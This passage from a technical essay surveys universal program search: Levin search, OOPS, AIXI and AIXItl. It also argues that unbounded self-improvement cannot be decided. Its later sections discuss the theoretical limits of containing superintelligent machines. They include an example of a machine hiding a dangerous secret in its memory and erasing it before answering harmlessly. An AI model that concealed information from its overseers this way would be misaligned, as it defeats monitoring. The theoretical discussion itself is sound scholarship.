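Factoring meets this condition, since multiplication is fast. In *The AGINAO Self-Programming Engine*, a paper about a project to create human-level intelligence in a small humanoid robot, Skaba (2012) supposes there is a factoring algorithm better than any yet known. A mathematician might need exceptional creativity to discover it, but a universal search could find it with no understanding of number theory, using multiplication to reject the programs that fail.

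Multiplying the factors a program outputs confirms its answer for that number but doesn't show that it would factor any other. A program that stored the answer would pass. If a 200-bit number is the product of two 100-bit primes, a program that stores one prime and divides to get the other needs little more than 100 bits, which may well be shorter than a good general algorithm. To find a general algorithm, the searcher would have to test each candidate on enough numbers that storing all the answers would take more bits than a program that computes them.

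Skaba notes that nobody knows what a search for general intelligence should measure. Testing each seed would also be slow, because it would not start with a complete mind. A robot running it might need about three years of experience before anyone could judge the result, however fast its processor. Giving three years to every 30-bit candidate would take more than three billion robot-years.

Checking takes even longer when a task involves chance. Hernández-Orallo points out that a good program can fail such a task through bad luck, and that even a million successes do not rule out a later failure. He therefore replaces the single check with repeated trials, which continue until the program's average result is probably close enough to the best possible. For example, being 95% confident that a program fails less than 1% of the time requires about 300 successes in a row. If the trials take up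 most of the running time, they make the search about 300 times longer, which adds about eight bits to the base-2 logarithm of its length.

Hutter says that Levin search does not fit some problems, including reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by acting in an environment. A searcher could instead accept any program that passes a finite intelligence test, or require a proof of improvement, but either would change what counts as success. Yampolskiy describes a brute-force approach that combines Levin search with the proof requirement.

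### Reusing earlier solutions

Levin search starts from nothing each time, so it makes no use of what earlier searches found. Chedid describes a remedy that Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory, proposed in 1985. A new program could consist largely of references to solutions of earlier problems. If a library held 1,000 useful routines, it would take about ten bits to name one, so a program that called five would need only about 50 bits, even if each routine were hundreds of bits long. The search would still have to find the routines first, but it could do so one at a time. Finding five 40-bit routines separately takes about 5 × 2^40 trials, compared with 2^200 for finding them all at once.

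In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) extend this idea to agents built on language models, which solve problems by generating long chains of reasoning. They consider only tasks whose solutions can be checked, such as writing code that must pass given tests or writing a proof that a program can verify. An agent could always solve such tasks by brute force, so learning can only save time. They prove that each bit of information the training data share with the solution can at most halve the search time. This matches Silva's trade-off, although the two proofs concern different kinds of search.

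Schmidhuber tested the reuse of solutions in 2002 with a system called the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, which works through a series of tasks in order. When OOPS finds a program that solves the current task, it stores that program permanently, and later programs can call it or copy and edit it. On the next task, OOPS spends half its time on programs that begin with the latest successful one, and it has to test these only on the new task. It spends the other half on fresh programs, which have to solve all the tasks so far.

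OOPS builds programs from whole instructions instead of single bits, and each program's share of the time is the product of its instructions' probabilities. A program can change these probabilities while OOPS is still writing it. Its first few instructions might make certain others more likely to come next, which would redirect the search for the rest of the program.

The main test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks. But a short procedure generates all of them. It moves all the disks except the largest to the spare peg, moves the largest to its destination, and then moves the others on top of it, calling itself to move each smaller stack. Success is easy to check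 because the puzzle is finished when the first two pegs are empty.

At first, OOPS could not solve the puzzle with more than three disks in a week on a personal computer. Schmidhuber then had it start with 30 easier tasks, each of which was to write a number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s. It solved the first in less than a second and the next four within about an hour, by adding more and more instructions to the same clumsy program. After about seven hours it replaced that program with a short one that called itself and worked for any number. The remaining 24 tasks took it about 20 milliseconds.

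OOPS then returned to the Towers of Hanoi. It solved the puzzle with one disk almost at once, but two disks took more than a day. About three days into the experiment, it found a ten-instruction program that solved the puzzle with three disks and worked for any number. By the end of the fourth day it had finished every puzzle up to 30 disks. It had tested about 94 billion beginnings of programs in 679 billion steps, an average of seven steps each, because most failed almost immediately.

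The first three instructions of the final program raised the probabilities of the instructions in the earlier solution, rather than calling that solution. The other seven built the procedure for moving the disks. The probability of the whole program was about 9 × 10^-11, equivalent to a length of 33 bits. If the probabilities had not been raised, the seven essential instructions would have had a probability of about 4.5 × 10^-14, equivalent to 44 bits. Schmidhuber puts the gain at a factor of about 1,000 and estimates that the search would have taken several years without it, instead of a few days.

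Schmidhuber had supplied much of the solution. OOPS started with 73 instructions, including one that moved a disk and two that swapped the roles of the pegs. Three others assembled recursive procedures, which call themselves, and both general programs that OOPS found use all three. He had also made some useful instructions more probable from the start, and he chose the easier tasks to teach OOPS about recursive procedures. He discloses these choices and calculates that if OOPS had started with only the seven instructions in the main part of the solution, it could have solved the ten-disk puzzle within an hour without training.

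The experiment therefore shows that reuse can work, but the program it found was already within about 44 bits of what the system knew. Schmidhuber estimated that a computer with the mass of the Sun, working at the limits of physics, might take less than a minute to find 200 new bits of a program that needed 10^20 steps to run, but would need more than 10^21 years to find 300.

OOPS could not verify that its ten-instruction program was general. It had tested the program only up to 30 disks, whereas Schmidhuber could tell from the code that it would work for more. Schmidhuber (2003) acknowledges in *The New AI* that when a series of tasks has no known end, one can typically never know whether the current program will solve all the tasks still to come. OOPS would therefore keep spending up to half its time searching for alternatives, even if its program never failed again.

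## Search over all programs in AIXI and AIXItl

Levin search needs a fast way to check whether a solution is correct, and most of an intelligent agent's actions cannot be checked this way. A driver, for example, has no test for whether the last turn of the wheel was right and can only see what happens next. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, introduced in 2000, is designed for this situation. It considers every program that could describe the world and uses the agent's experience to rule programs out.

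### The formula

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the agent and its environment take turns. In cycle k the agent outputs an action aₖ. The environment replies with a perception xₖ, which consists of an observation and a number rₖ, the reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible up to some final cycle m. If it knew which program ran the environment, it could work out the best plan in advance. AIXI does not know this, so it considers them all:

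aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(xₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(xₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(xₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^-l(q)

The symbol in round brackets after each max or Σ is the quantity that varies. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

The last sum is over the programs q that could be the environment, which are those that output exactly the perceptions x₁ to xₘ when given the actions a₁ to aₘ. Some of those perceptions have already happened, so this excludes every program that would have produced a different past. Each remaining program has weight 2^-l(q), where l(q) is its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another counts about a thousandth as much.

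The square brackets contain the total reward from now to the final cycle. Each possible future counts in proportion to the weight of the programs that would produce it.

AIXI plans by alternating max and Σ. The Σ sums over all possible replies from the environment because the agent cannot choose among them, while max takes the best next action because the agent can choose it after seeing the reply. The arg max selects the action that begins the best plan. AIXI performs that action, receives a perception and repeats the calculation.

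Suppose that AIXI can output only 0 or 1 and that only three programs could be the environment. Program A, with two bits, pays a reward of 1 whenever the agent outputs 0. Program B, with three bits, pays 1 whenever the agent outputs 1. Program C, with four bits, is adapted from an example of Hutter's about heaven and hell. If the agent's first action is 1, C pays 1 in every cycle, and if it is 0, C never pays anything. With ten cycles to go, the best plans earn the following totals:

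| Program | Weight | Total if the first action is 0 | Total if the first action is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | 10 | 9 |
| B | 1/8 | 9 | 10 |
| C | 1/16 | 0 | 10 |
| Weighted total | | 3.625 | 4.125 |

If AIXI outputs 1 and receives no reward, the environment must be A, and AIXI can switch to 0 and collect the other nine rewards. If it receives a reward, it can keep outputting 1, which is the right output in both B and C.

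AIXI therefore outputs 1, although A favours 0 and has more weight than B and C together. A wrong first action loses one reward under A but all reward under C. If only one cycle remained, there would be no later rewards to lose, and AIXI would output 0. With two cycles left, both actions have a weighted total of 5/8, and such ties cause problems in computing AIXI.

AIXI would earn nothing if the environment were C with 0 and 1 swapped. Hutter uses a pair of environments like this to show that no agent can do well in every environment. AIXI is optimal only in the weighted average over environments.

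### A search for descriptions of the world

The programs in AIXI's list are candidate environments, not candidate minds like those in the thought experiment, and AIXI does not run them to see whether one becomes intelligent. AIXI is also not a seed program, because it applies the same formula in every cycle and so learns about its environment without improving its method.

The thought experiment uses the same list of programs as AIXI and the same preference for short ones. AIXI gives each program a weight equal to its share of computing time in Levin search. But AIXI can reject wrong candidates, because it discards any program that predicts the wrong perception. The thought experiment can't reject worthless seed programs this way, because they make no predictions that experience could refute.

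With this test, AIXI's kind of learning needs very little data. Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2017) cites Solomonoff's 1978 proof that the total error of a predictor with weights like AIXI's is bounded, even over an endless sequence. If the source of the data has a complexity of 1,000 bits, the expected sum of the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities is at most about 350. Finding a 1,000-bit program by trial and error would take about 2^1000 trials.

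Hutter considers this separation of data from computing time one of the theory's main insights. His example is a message encrypted with RSA, which anyone who can factor a certain large number can decrypt. AIXI would need very little data to learn to decrypt it, because "find the prime factors and use them" is a short instruction. Factoring the number might take longer than the age of the universe, but AIXI's definition sets no limit on computing time.

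### Why no program can compute AIXI

Calculating the sum over q exactly requires knowing which programs produce the agent's history. Some programs run forever without finishing their next output, and no general method can identify these. A computer can dovetail the programs and add 2^-l(q) whenever one produces the right output. The running total rises towards the true value, but the computer cannot calculate the remaining difference.

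Leike and Hutter prove that no program can compute AIXI's actions. If one could, it would be possible to write an environment that runs this program alongside the agent. The environment would give no reward as long as the agent acted as AIXI would, and the maximum reward of 1 in every cycle after the first deviation.

This environment is computable, so it has some fixed weight w. If AIXI follows its own policy there, it gets no reward, and as it learns to predict this, the value it expects from that policy falls towards zero. But deviating always has an expected value of at least w, because this environment would then give the full reward. At some point AIXI must therefore prefer to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

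Some questions that no program can decide are computable in the limit, meaning that a program can output a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, though nothing indicates when they have settled. Halting is an example, since a program can guess that another program never halts, then switch its guess to "halts" if that program stops.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* states that a computer can approximate AIXI's action in this way. But the computer's guess may never settle if two actions are exactly equal in value, as in the toy example with two cycles left. The higher estimate might keep switching between 0 and 1 forever. Either action would do, but the computer cannot establish that they are equal.

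Accepting a small loss removes this difficulty. A computer can keep its current choice until the estimate for another action is higher by a fixed margin. Since the estimates converge, it switches only finitely many times. Leike and Hutter prove that for any positive margin, some policy within that margin of the optimum is computable in the limit. If the environment is known, computable and certain never to end, a near-optimal policy is computable outright, so the difficulty comes from having to consider every program.

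Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, identify a second obstacle, which is that AIXI's original definition counts only futures in which the environment goes on forever. If one action earns a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another earns a tiny reward and then nothing forever, the original definition favours the second action. A revised definition that counts rewards as they arrive corrects this and makes near-optimal policies computable in the limit.

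Both papers state that exact AIXI is not computable even in the limit. Their theorems prove this for the original definition with an infinite future, on at least one universal machine. For the revised definition, they prove that AIXI is not computable but leave open whether it is computable in the limit.

Near-optimal agents can also be as hard to compute as the halting problem. Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine that gives large weight to an environment with two actions. After a history that encodes the number n, one action earns half the maximum reward forever. The other earns the maximum reward forever if the nth program halts, and otherwise the environment ends. Any agent within one ninth of the optimum must choose the second action if and only if the nth program halts, so its choices would solve the halting problem.

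### AIXItl

AIXItl avoids these problems by setting limits. Hutter also considered keeping AIXI's formula and using only short, fast environment programs, but found this uninteresting in practice because the planning would still be brute force. In chess, such an agent would be guaranteed to beat only other brute-force players, which play poorly if they have to move within a reasonable time.

AIXItl instead searches through policies, which are complete programs for choosing actions. Each is at most l bits long and runs for at most t steps per cycle. This search is much closer to the thought experiment because the candidates are agents.

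Hutter notes that running every program within given limits is an elementary idea, and that the crucial part of his construction is the rule for selecting among them. Each policy outputs an action and an estimate of the weighted total reward it will earn. If AIXItl selected policies by these estimates alone, a worthless policy could be chosen by always printing an enormous number. AIXItl therefore admits only policies whose estimates are proven never to exceed the true value under AIXI's weights. No program can compute that value exactly, but a computer can approximate it from below, so such proofs are possible.

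In a setup phase, AIXItl generates every string of a chosen length P and checks whether it is a proof, in a fixed logical system, that some policy never overestimates its own expected reward. It keeps the policies that have such a proof and are at most l bits long. In each cycle, it runs all of these policies on the history so far. If a policy takes more than t steps, AIXItl stops it and sets its estimate to zero. AIXItl then performs the action chosen by the policy with the highest estimate. Hutter calls this a "best vote" because a single policy, rather than the majority, decides the action.

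Suppose that four policies face the toy environment with ten cycles to go:

- The first outputs 0 with an estimate of 3.6, just below the true value of 3.625.
- The second outputs 1 with an estimate of 4.0.
- The third outputs 0 with an estimate of 1,000, but it has no proof, so the setup phase has already removed it.
- The fourth takes more than t steps, so its estimate is zero.

AIXItl outputs 1. If the second policy had a lower estimate of 3.0, AIXItl would output 0, even though 1 is the better action. Hutter acknowledges that AIXItl is superior only to policies that can justify their outputs. A good policy loses the vote if its estimates are too low, and it never enters the vote if the proof that those estimates are valid is too long or does not exist.

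AIXItl takes on the order of 2^l × t steps per cycle, the same product as in Levin search. If l is 40 and t is a million, the supercomputer from the earlier calculations again takes about one second. But Levin search stops when an answer passes the check, while AIXItl has to repeat this computation for every action.

The setup phase takes on the order of P² × 2^P steps, because there are 2^P strings and checking each takes about P² steps. For proofs of 100 bits, this is about 1.3 × 10^34 steps, which would take the supercomputer 400 million years. A hundred bits is only about a dozen characters of text, and the proof has to specify a policy that may take up 40 of those bits. Hutter expects the proofs to be much longer than the policies. Within Lloyd's limit of 10^120 operations, the whole universe could have completed the setup only for proofs of up to about 381 bits.

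In every cycle, AIXItl's estimate is at least as high as that of any policy within the limits that has a short enough proof. If one of those policies were a self-improving program, AIXItl would match it. Nobody would have to identify that program or decide whether it will go on improving, because AIXItl selects policies only by their provable prospects at the moment.

This works only within fixed limits. A policy that improves until it needs more than t steps per cycle drops out of the vote, and AIXItl never raises t. A policy may also have to take over in the middle of another policy's plan, which Hutter compares to continuing someone else's game of chess.

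AIXItl is optimal because it includes every candidate within its limits, which also makes it a brute-force search. Hutter describes the search for proofs as "blind exhaustive search" and considers it inferior to human thinking only in computing time. He also concedes that the theory moves the problem of AI to a different level and does not offer a practical solution.

AIXItl's program is short because its length grows only with the logarithms of the three limits. A search through all bit strings would therefore reach AIXItl fairly early, but would then have to run its setup phase to completion.

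### Whether AIXI can represent changes to its own code

AIXI's definition treats the agent and the environment as two separate machines that exchange messages but cannot access each other's working memory. A real computer is part of the world it acts on, so heat or physical tampering can change what it computes. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls agents like AIXI "dualistic" because they exist outside their environment, and adds that they have to be larger than that environment. Critics conclude that AIXI cannot reason about rewriting itself, which would make it a poor model of recursive self-improvement.

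One reply is that AIXI can model many changes to the agent as changes to the environment. If someone crosses the wires to a robot's wheels, the command "left" turns the robot right, and AIXI's list of programs includes one that describes this behaviour.

The same applies to some changes to the agent's code. Suppose AIXI has 100 cycles left and can get a reward of 1 in each by choosing the right action. Pressing a button gives an immediate reward of 10 but overwrites the agent's code with a program that always outputs 0, which is the right action half the time. Two environment programs fit the history so far. Under the shorter one, pressing the button only gives the reward, so it is worth 110 in total. Under the longer one, it also makes every later action have the effect of 0, so it is worth 60. Not pressing the button is worth 100 under both.

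If the longer program has one extra bit, the shorter one has twice its weight. Pressing is then worth about 93 on average, and AIXI does not press the button. If the longer program has three extra bits, pressing is worth about 104, and AIXI presses it. AIXI can therefore avoid damage to its code without any concept of that code, if the programs that predict the damage have enough weight. It could gather evidence by watching the button's effect on other robots, but it cannot learn by experimenting on itself. Hutter makes a similar point about a robot whose battery runs flat without warning. The robot cannot learn from its first failure because it never runs again, so it needs some built-in ability to look after itself.

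This reply works less well for improvements than for damage. AIXI's formula assumes that the agent will choose perfectly in every later cycle, so better code could not improve those choices. AIXItl's choices are imperfect and would benefit from faster code or a higher t, but its definition does not connect its actions to its own limits.

The reply also fails when the environment contains another AIXI. No program can compute AIXI, so no program on the list describes such an environment exactly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains this problem and extends the theory to environments that may contain other universal agents.

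In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to formalize the common criticisms of AIXI as theorems. They focus on a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its perceptions.

Other researchers add self-modification to the definition. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), every action consists of something to do in the world and the name of the policy to follow next. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) also models agents that can change their goals. According to that paper, designers who neglect self-modification are likely to build agents that evaluate the future in one of two faulty ways.

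A planning agent can therefore represent the choice of its own successor if its definition allows this, which AIXI's original definition does not. But these models do not make a good successor easier to find, because choosing from all possible policies is again a search through all programs.

### AIXI as the upper end of machine intelligence

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, examines how AI might develop after it reaches the human level. On its scale, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who worked on a single problem for ten years. The scale ends with universal AI, which AIXI defines and which real systems can only approach from below.

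AIXI is a learning method, so Genewein and colleagues argue that a fair comparison with a trained model would give AIXI the same training data. Even then, a more specialised system might do better on a particular set of tests. AIXI is guaranteed to perform best only when the range of tasks is broad enough.

The report does not recommend approaching AIXI by brute force, because steady gains in intelligence would require very rapidly growing computing power. In AIXItl, for example, doubling the computing power per cycle allows policies only one bit longer. According to Genewein and colleagues, simply giving a brute-force search more computing power fails in almost every realistic domain, and breakthroughs come from making the search more efficient.

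They do see a connection between AIXI and current AI. Training a large model to predict text is a form of compression, and they view it as a resource-limited approximation of AIXI's predictor. Adding planning would complete the approximation of AIXI. They consider this a reason to think current methods might reach ASI, but call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

The end of the scale also depends on the choice of universal machine. For prediction, changing the machine changes the error bounds by only a constant, but Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that nobody has proved anything similar for AIXI. They show that an unlucky or malicious choice of machine can make AIXI misbehave drastically.

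Suppose the machine in the toy example has a one-bit program D, which gives a reward of 1 in every cycle until the agent first outputs 1, and no reward from then on. D has a weight of 1/2, so with ten cycles to go it adds 5 to the weighted total for outputting 0 and nothing to the total for outputting 1. AIXI now outputs 0, and if the real environment is C, it never receives any reward.

Hutter also argued for AIXI on the grounds that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property when the environments include all computable ones, so it does not distinguish AIXI from an agent that always outputs 0. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggest that training on as much data as possible from sources that matter may be the remedy.

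## Why no procedure can recognise unbounded self-improvement

AIXItl never has to identify a self-improving program, but the search for a seed program ends only when the searcher picks out one run and concludes that it will keep improving. No procedure can decide this correctly for every program, because the halting problem is undecidable.

### The halting problem

No program can always determine whether a given program halts. If such a program H existed, someone could write a program G that runs H on G's own code and then does the opposite of H's output. G would loop forever if H output "halts" and would halt if H output "runs forever", so H would be wrong about G in both cases.

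So no program can confirm every case of a program running forever. If one could, a searcher could solve the halting problem by applying it to a program Q while also running Q. Either Q would halt or the confirmation would arrive, so the searcher would always get an answer.

### Passing one level and passing every level

A searcher might settle for a program whose score passes a fixed level, such as 100, at some step of its run. Unbounded self-improvement demands much more, because the score must eventually pass every level.

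Whether a program's score ever passes 100 is semi-decidable. The score is computable, so the searcher can run the program, calculate the score after each step and stop when it exceeds 100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* explains the general principle, which Stephen Kleene proved in 1936. A mechanical check that always finishes can establish whether a record of a program's computation is correct and complete, but the search for such a record may go on forever. By dovetailing, the searcher can run all programs at once and will eventually find one that passes 100 if one exists.

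The searcher cannot always confirm that a program will never pass 100. A program could run another program, Q, and, if Q halts, output a stored piece of work that scores 101. Its score would pass 100 if and only if Q halts, so a procedure that could always tell whether a program will pass 100 would solve the halting problem.

After finding a program that passes 100, the searcher could raise the level to 1,000 and then to a million. Each search would succeed if the list contained a good enough program. But a program that has passed a million may stop improving at a million and one, and until then the searcher could not distinguish it from one that keeps improving forever.

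### Attaching an improver to another program

Suppose at least one program improves without limit, and call it the improver. We can attach it to any other program Q so that the improver's progress depends on whether Q halts.

One way to combine Q with the improver is to alternate single steps of each and shut both down if Q ever halts. The combined program improves without limit if Q runs forever, but if Q halts, the score stays at the level it had reached. Another way is to run Q first and start the improver only when Q halts. This program improves without limit if and only if Q halts.

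Let Q be a program that halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Suppose one program improves itself until Q halts, and another starts improving itself forever once Q halts. The first will improve forever if the conjecture is true, and the second will if it is false. A procedure would have to settle the conjecture to classify either program correctly.

The same applies to every Q. If Q runs forever, the program that shuts down when Q halts improves without limit. A procedure that could confirm every case of unbounded self-improvement would therefore confirm every case in which Q runs forever, which no procedure can do. A procedure that could confirm every failure to improve without limit would do the same using the program that waits for Q to halt, since that program fails exactly when Q runs forever. So neither unbounded self-improvement nor its absence is even semi-decidable.

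A slightly more elaborate construction shows exactly how hard the question is. Let M be any program that takes a whole number as input. We can build a program that runs M on 0 and, when M halts, runs the improver until its score passes 1. It then runs M on 1, runs the improver until its score passes 2, runs M on 2, and so on. The improver finishes each stage because its score eventually passes every level, so only M can stall the program. If M halts on every input, the score is unbounded. If M never halts on some input, such as 17, the program gets stuck and its score stops rising.

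For example, M might take a number n and search for two primes larger than n that differ by two, such as 17 and 19. The combined program then improves without limit if and only if there are infinitely many such pairs. If M instead searched for a single prime larger than n, the program would improve without limit, because Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes.

### The level of the question

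Logicians sort questions like these into the arithmetical hierarchy by how "there is" and "for every" alternate in them. A class is labelled Σ (sigma) if "there is" comes first and Π (pi) if "for every" comes first, and the number after the letter counts the alternating blocks.

| Question about a program | Form | Level | Can a procedure confirm every yes? | Can a procedure confirm every no? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
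| Does the score ever pass 100? | There is a step at which it does | Σ₁ | Yes | No |
| Does the score never pass 100? | For every step, it does not | Π₁ | No | Yes |
| Does the score pass every level? | For every level, there is a step at which it does | Π₂ | No | No |

Recognising unbounded self-improvement is as hard as answering any Π₂ question. Such a question asks whether, for every number y, there is a number z that passes some mechanical check. If M takes y as its input and searches for such a z, it halts on every input exactly when the answer is yes. A procedure that recognised unbounded self-improvement could therefore answer every Π₂ question.

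Even an imaginary device that instantly answered every halting question would not be enough to confirm that a program improves without limit. The searcher could use it to ask whether the program's score ever passes 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. If the program stalls, one answer will be no, and the searcher can reject the program. But if it improves without limit, every answer will be yes and there will always be another level to ask about.

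Halting is computable in the limit, which means that a procedure can keep revising its guess until it settles on the right answer, but unbounded self-improvement is not. Suppose that some procedure's guesses about whether a program would improve without limit always settled on the right answer. We could then write a program that runs the procedure on itself and improves by another level whenever the current guess is "it will stall". If the guesses settle on "it will stall", the program improves without limit. If they settle on "it will improve without limit", the program stops improving. The procedure's guesses about this program therefore either settle on the wrong answer or never settle.

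In practice a searcher would probably judge whether a program has stopped improving by how long ago it last improved. This method would fail on a program whose pauses between improvements keep getting longer, because each pause would seem permanent until the next improvement.

### Whether there is anything to recognise

All these constructions assume that an unbounded improver exists. If none exists, a program that always prints "no" is right about every candidate, so the question is trivially decidable, even if nobody knows that the program is right. This would not help the searcher, because the list would contain no unbounded improver.

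For some scores, a program that improves without limit certainly exists. If the score is the largest number a program has printed, a program that counts upwards qualifies, and so does Mahoney's self-rewriting example. Nobody knows whether such a program exists for intelligence. Yampolskiy considers it possible that every self-improving program will run out of significant improvements after a finite number of rewrites. He also reports the opposing argument that intelligence is the ability to find patterns, and that a pattern can always involve more variables. That would leave room for the score to rise, but it does not show that any program could keep finding harder patterns.

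Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that no program can improve itself intentionally. Suppose a program that cannot solve a certain problem rewrites itself and then solves it. The rewriting was part of how it reached the solution, so the original program could solve the problem, which is a contradiction. This argument uses "can solve" in two different senses. A program may be unable to solve a problem within an hour but able to solve it after a year of rewriting itself. The score can rise without contradiction if it measures what the program can do within an hour.

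Whether the question is trivial can depend only on the scale. Hutter's measure of intelligence has an upper limit, so no program passes every level on it, but a program that came arbitrarily close to the limit would pass every level on the rescaled measure 1/(1 − I), where I is the original score. Hutter's measure is uncomputable, so a searcher would have to use a computable substitute, but that could be rescaled in the same way.

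Hutter finds the original scale more natural. On that scale, a chess program with an intelligence of 0.001 is a thousand times less intelligent than a perfect player, not infinitely less. But he suggests that in a society of agents close to the ceiling, a tiny advantage might decide which of them survive. He doubts that humans are near the ceiling, though he cannot rule it out. If they are, even machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than people but still comprehensible to them.

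### Faster thinking and greater intelligence

A program's score might also rise only because it runs faster. Hutter considers what happens when an agent, its environment, or both speed up. If both speed up equally, their interaction stays the same, and the inhabitants of a simulated world sped up this way would notice nothing unless they could see outside it. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation, which should improve its decisions, though what it can work out from a given amount of information may be limited. If only the environment speeds up, the agent receives more information for each decision, up to the limit of what it can process.

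Hutter is sure that minds differ in more than speed, since humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, without simply being faster.

This distinction matters for the construction with M because the improver has to wait while M runs, which may take an extremely long time on each input. The waiting makes no difference if the score measures only what a program can do. But if slowness lowers the score, the score might remain bounded even though M halts on every input, and the construction would no longer work as described.

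The two constructions with Q are less sensitive to speed. One runs the improver at about half speed, and the other delays its start until Q halts. Even if the score rewards speed, as long as the improver's score would still pass every level at half speed or after a late start, no procedure can confirm every case of unbounded self-improvement, and none can confirm every failure.

### Rice's theorem

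Many discussions of this subject rely on a more general result that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. It concerns properties of what a program computes, meaning the answer, if any, that it gives to each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property.

The proof resembles the construction that starts the improver late. Suppose that a program A has the property and that a program that never answers anything lacks it. For any program Q, we can write a new program that first runs Q and then behaves like A. If Q halts, the new program gives the same answers as A and has the property. If Q runs forever, the new program never answers and lacks the property. A procedure that recognised the property would therefore solve the halting problem. If the program that never answers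 has the property instead, the same argument works with a program A that lacks it.

Yampolskiy uses Rice's theorem to argue against program search. A search like Levin's has to test the programs it finds, and he takes the theorem to mean that nobody can test an arbitrarily chosen program for a property such as being very intelligent. He adds that programs designed for a specific goal avoid this problem, although they are still hard to test for other reasons. The objection therefore applies most directly to exhaustive search, which has to test whatever program comes next in the list.

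However, Rice's theorem does not fit unbounded self-improvement very well. It concerns only the answers a program gives when it halts, and a seed program that improves forever never halts, so by that standard it is equivalent to an empty loop. If we treated n as the input and the nth version of the seed as the answer, the theorem would apply to properties of the sequence of versions, but it would still not apply to a score that depends on running time. The constructions with Q and M avoid this difficulty because they work directly with the score.

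### A dispute about what the theorem covers

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) ask whether a procedure could inspect any program and its input and determine whether running the program on that input would harm people. They argue that it could not, using both a direct construction and Rice's theorem. The construction is a program that runs a machine T on an input I, in isolation from the world, and then does something harmful. This program does harm if and only if T halts on I, so a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem.

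They conclude that no procedure can block a superintelligent machine whenever it would do harm and allow it to run otherwise. This rules out only a perfect procedure. A procedure that blocked every such machine would prevent all the harm they might do, but also everything useful.

Alfonseca and colleagues then use Rice's theorem to argue that people may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. They state the theorem as though it covered any non-trivial property of a machine, and give displaying superintelligence as an example.

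In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) replies to the version of the paper published in 2021 and objects to this step. Fox calls any set of machines a trait. A trait is semantic if membership depends only on the answers a machine gives, and syntactic if it also depends on how the machine produces them. Rice's theorem covers only semantic traits. Having exactly ten internal states, for example, is a syntactic trait, and anyone can check for it by counting the states.

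Fox suspects that intelligence is syntactic because speed is part of it. If OpenAI had released a version of ChatGPT that took a year to answer each question, Fox argues, people would have thought it less intelligent, however impressive the answers. Slowing down a program need not change its answers, so a trait that requires speed cannot be semantic. Fox concludes that Alfonseca and colleagues have not shown intelligence to be undecidable, and that the question remains open until someone defines intelligence more precisely.

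Fox is right about Rice's theorem, but also points out that a syntactic trait can still be undecidable. One example is having an even length and halting on every input. Adding a meaningless bit to a program makes an odd length even without changing what the program does, so a procedure that recognised this trait could determine whether any given program halts on every input.

Fox also offers a test for proving some syntactic traits undecidable. A machine with a trait is robust if every machine that gives the same answers also has the trait. Fox proves that a trait is undecidable if at least one machine with the trait is robust and at least one, but only finitely many, are not. Fox suggests applying this test to intelligence, but also suspects that intelligence requires speed. If it does, no intelligent machine is robust, because a slow enough machine that gives the same answers would not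 be intelligent. The test then cannot settle whether intelligence is decidable.

A direct construction can show, under fairly mild conditions, that no procedure can recognise unbounded self-improvement. Let A be a fast, intelligent program that answers questions, and let Q be any program. We can write a new program that, when given a question of n characters, first runs Q for n steps. It then answers as A would if Q is still running, or prints gibberish if Q has halted. If Q runs forever, the new program always gives A's answers after a slight delay. If Q halts after 5,000 steps, the new program answers every question of 5,000 or more characters with gibberish.

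Suppose the definition of intelligence tolerates the slight delay and excludes programs that fail on all questions above some length. The new program is then intelligent if and only if Q runs forever, so intelligence is undecidable even if it requires speed. This argument would not apply to a definition that considered only questions up to a fixed length, with a time limit for each, because a searcher could in principle test a program on all of them.

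Fox also questions whether Rice's theorem applies to containment. A machine might write a dangerous secret in its memory, where an observer could read it, and erase it before giving a harmless answer. Whether the machine is contained would then depend on how it works as well as on its answers. This objection does not affect the construction that runs T and then does harm, because that construction does not use Rice's theorem. However, the construction does require that running T be harmless, and under Fox's stricter definition T might write the secret in its memory. The argument still works if the program can run T in an encoded form that reveals nothing.

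### The objection that only one program matters

Undecidability concerns all programs at once, and Fox stresses that Rice's theorem does not rule out settling the question for a particular program. The question cannot be undecidable for a single program, because the right answer is either yes or no, and one of two trivial procedures, "always answer yes" or "always answer no", gives it. Programmers often prove that a particular program halts, and Microsoft's T2 prover has done this automatically for parts of Windows device drivers.

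Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of programs, for example in train scheduling, but they consider these methods useless for superintelligent machines. They argue that such machines would use fully general programming languages and take the state of the world as input. The first reason is weak, since a program written in a general language may still be easy to analyse. The second is better, because a single program can have an undecidable halting problem if its input can vary. A universal machine is an example, since its input can be any other program.

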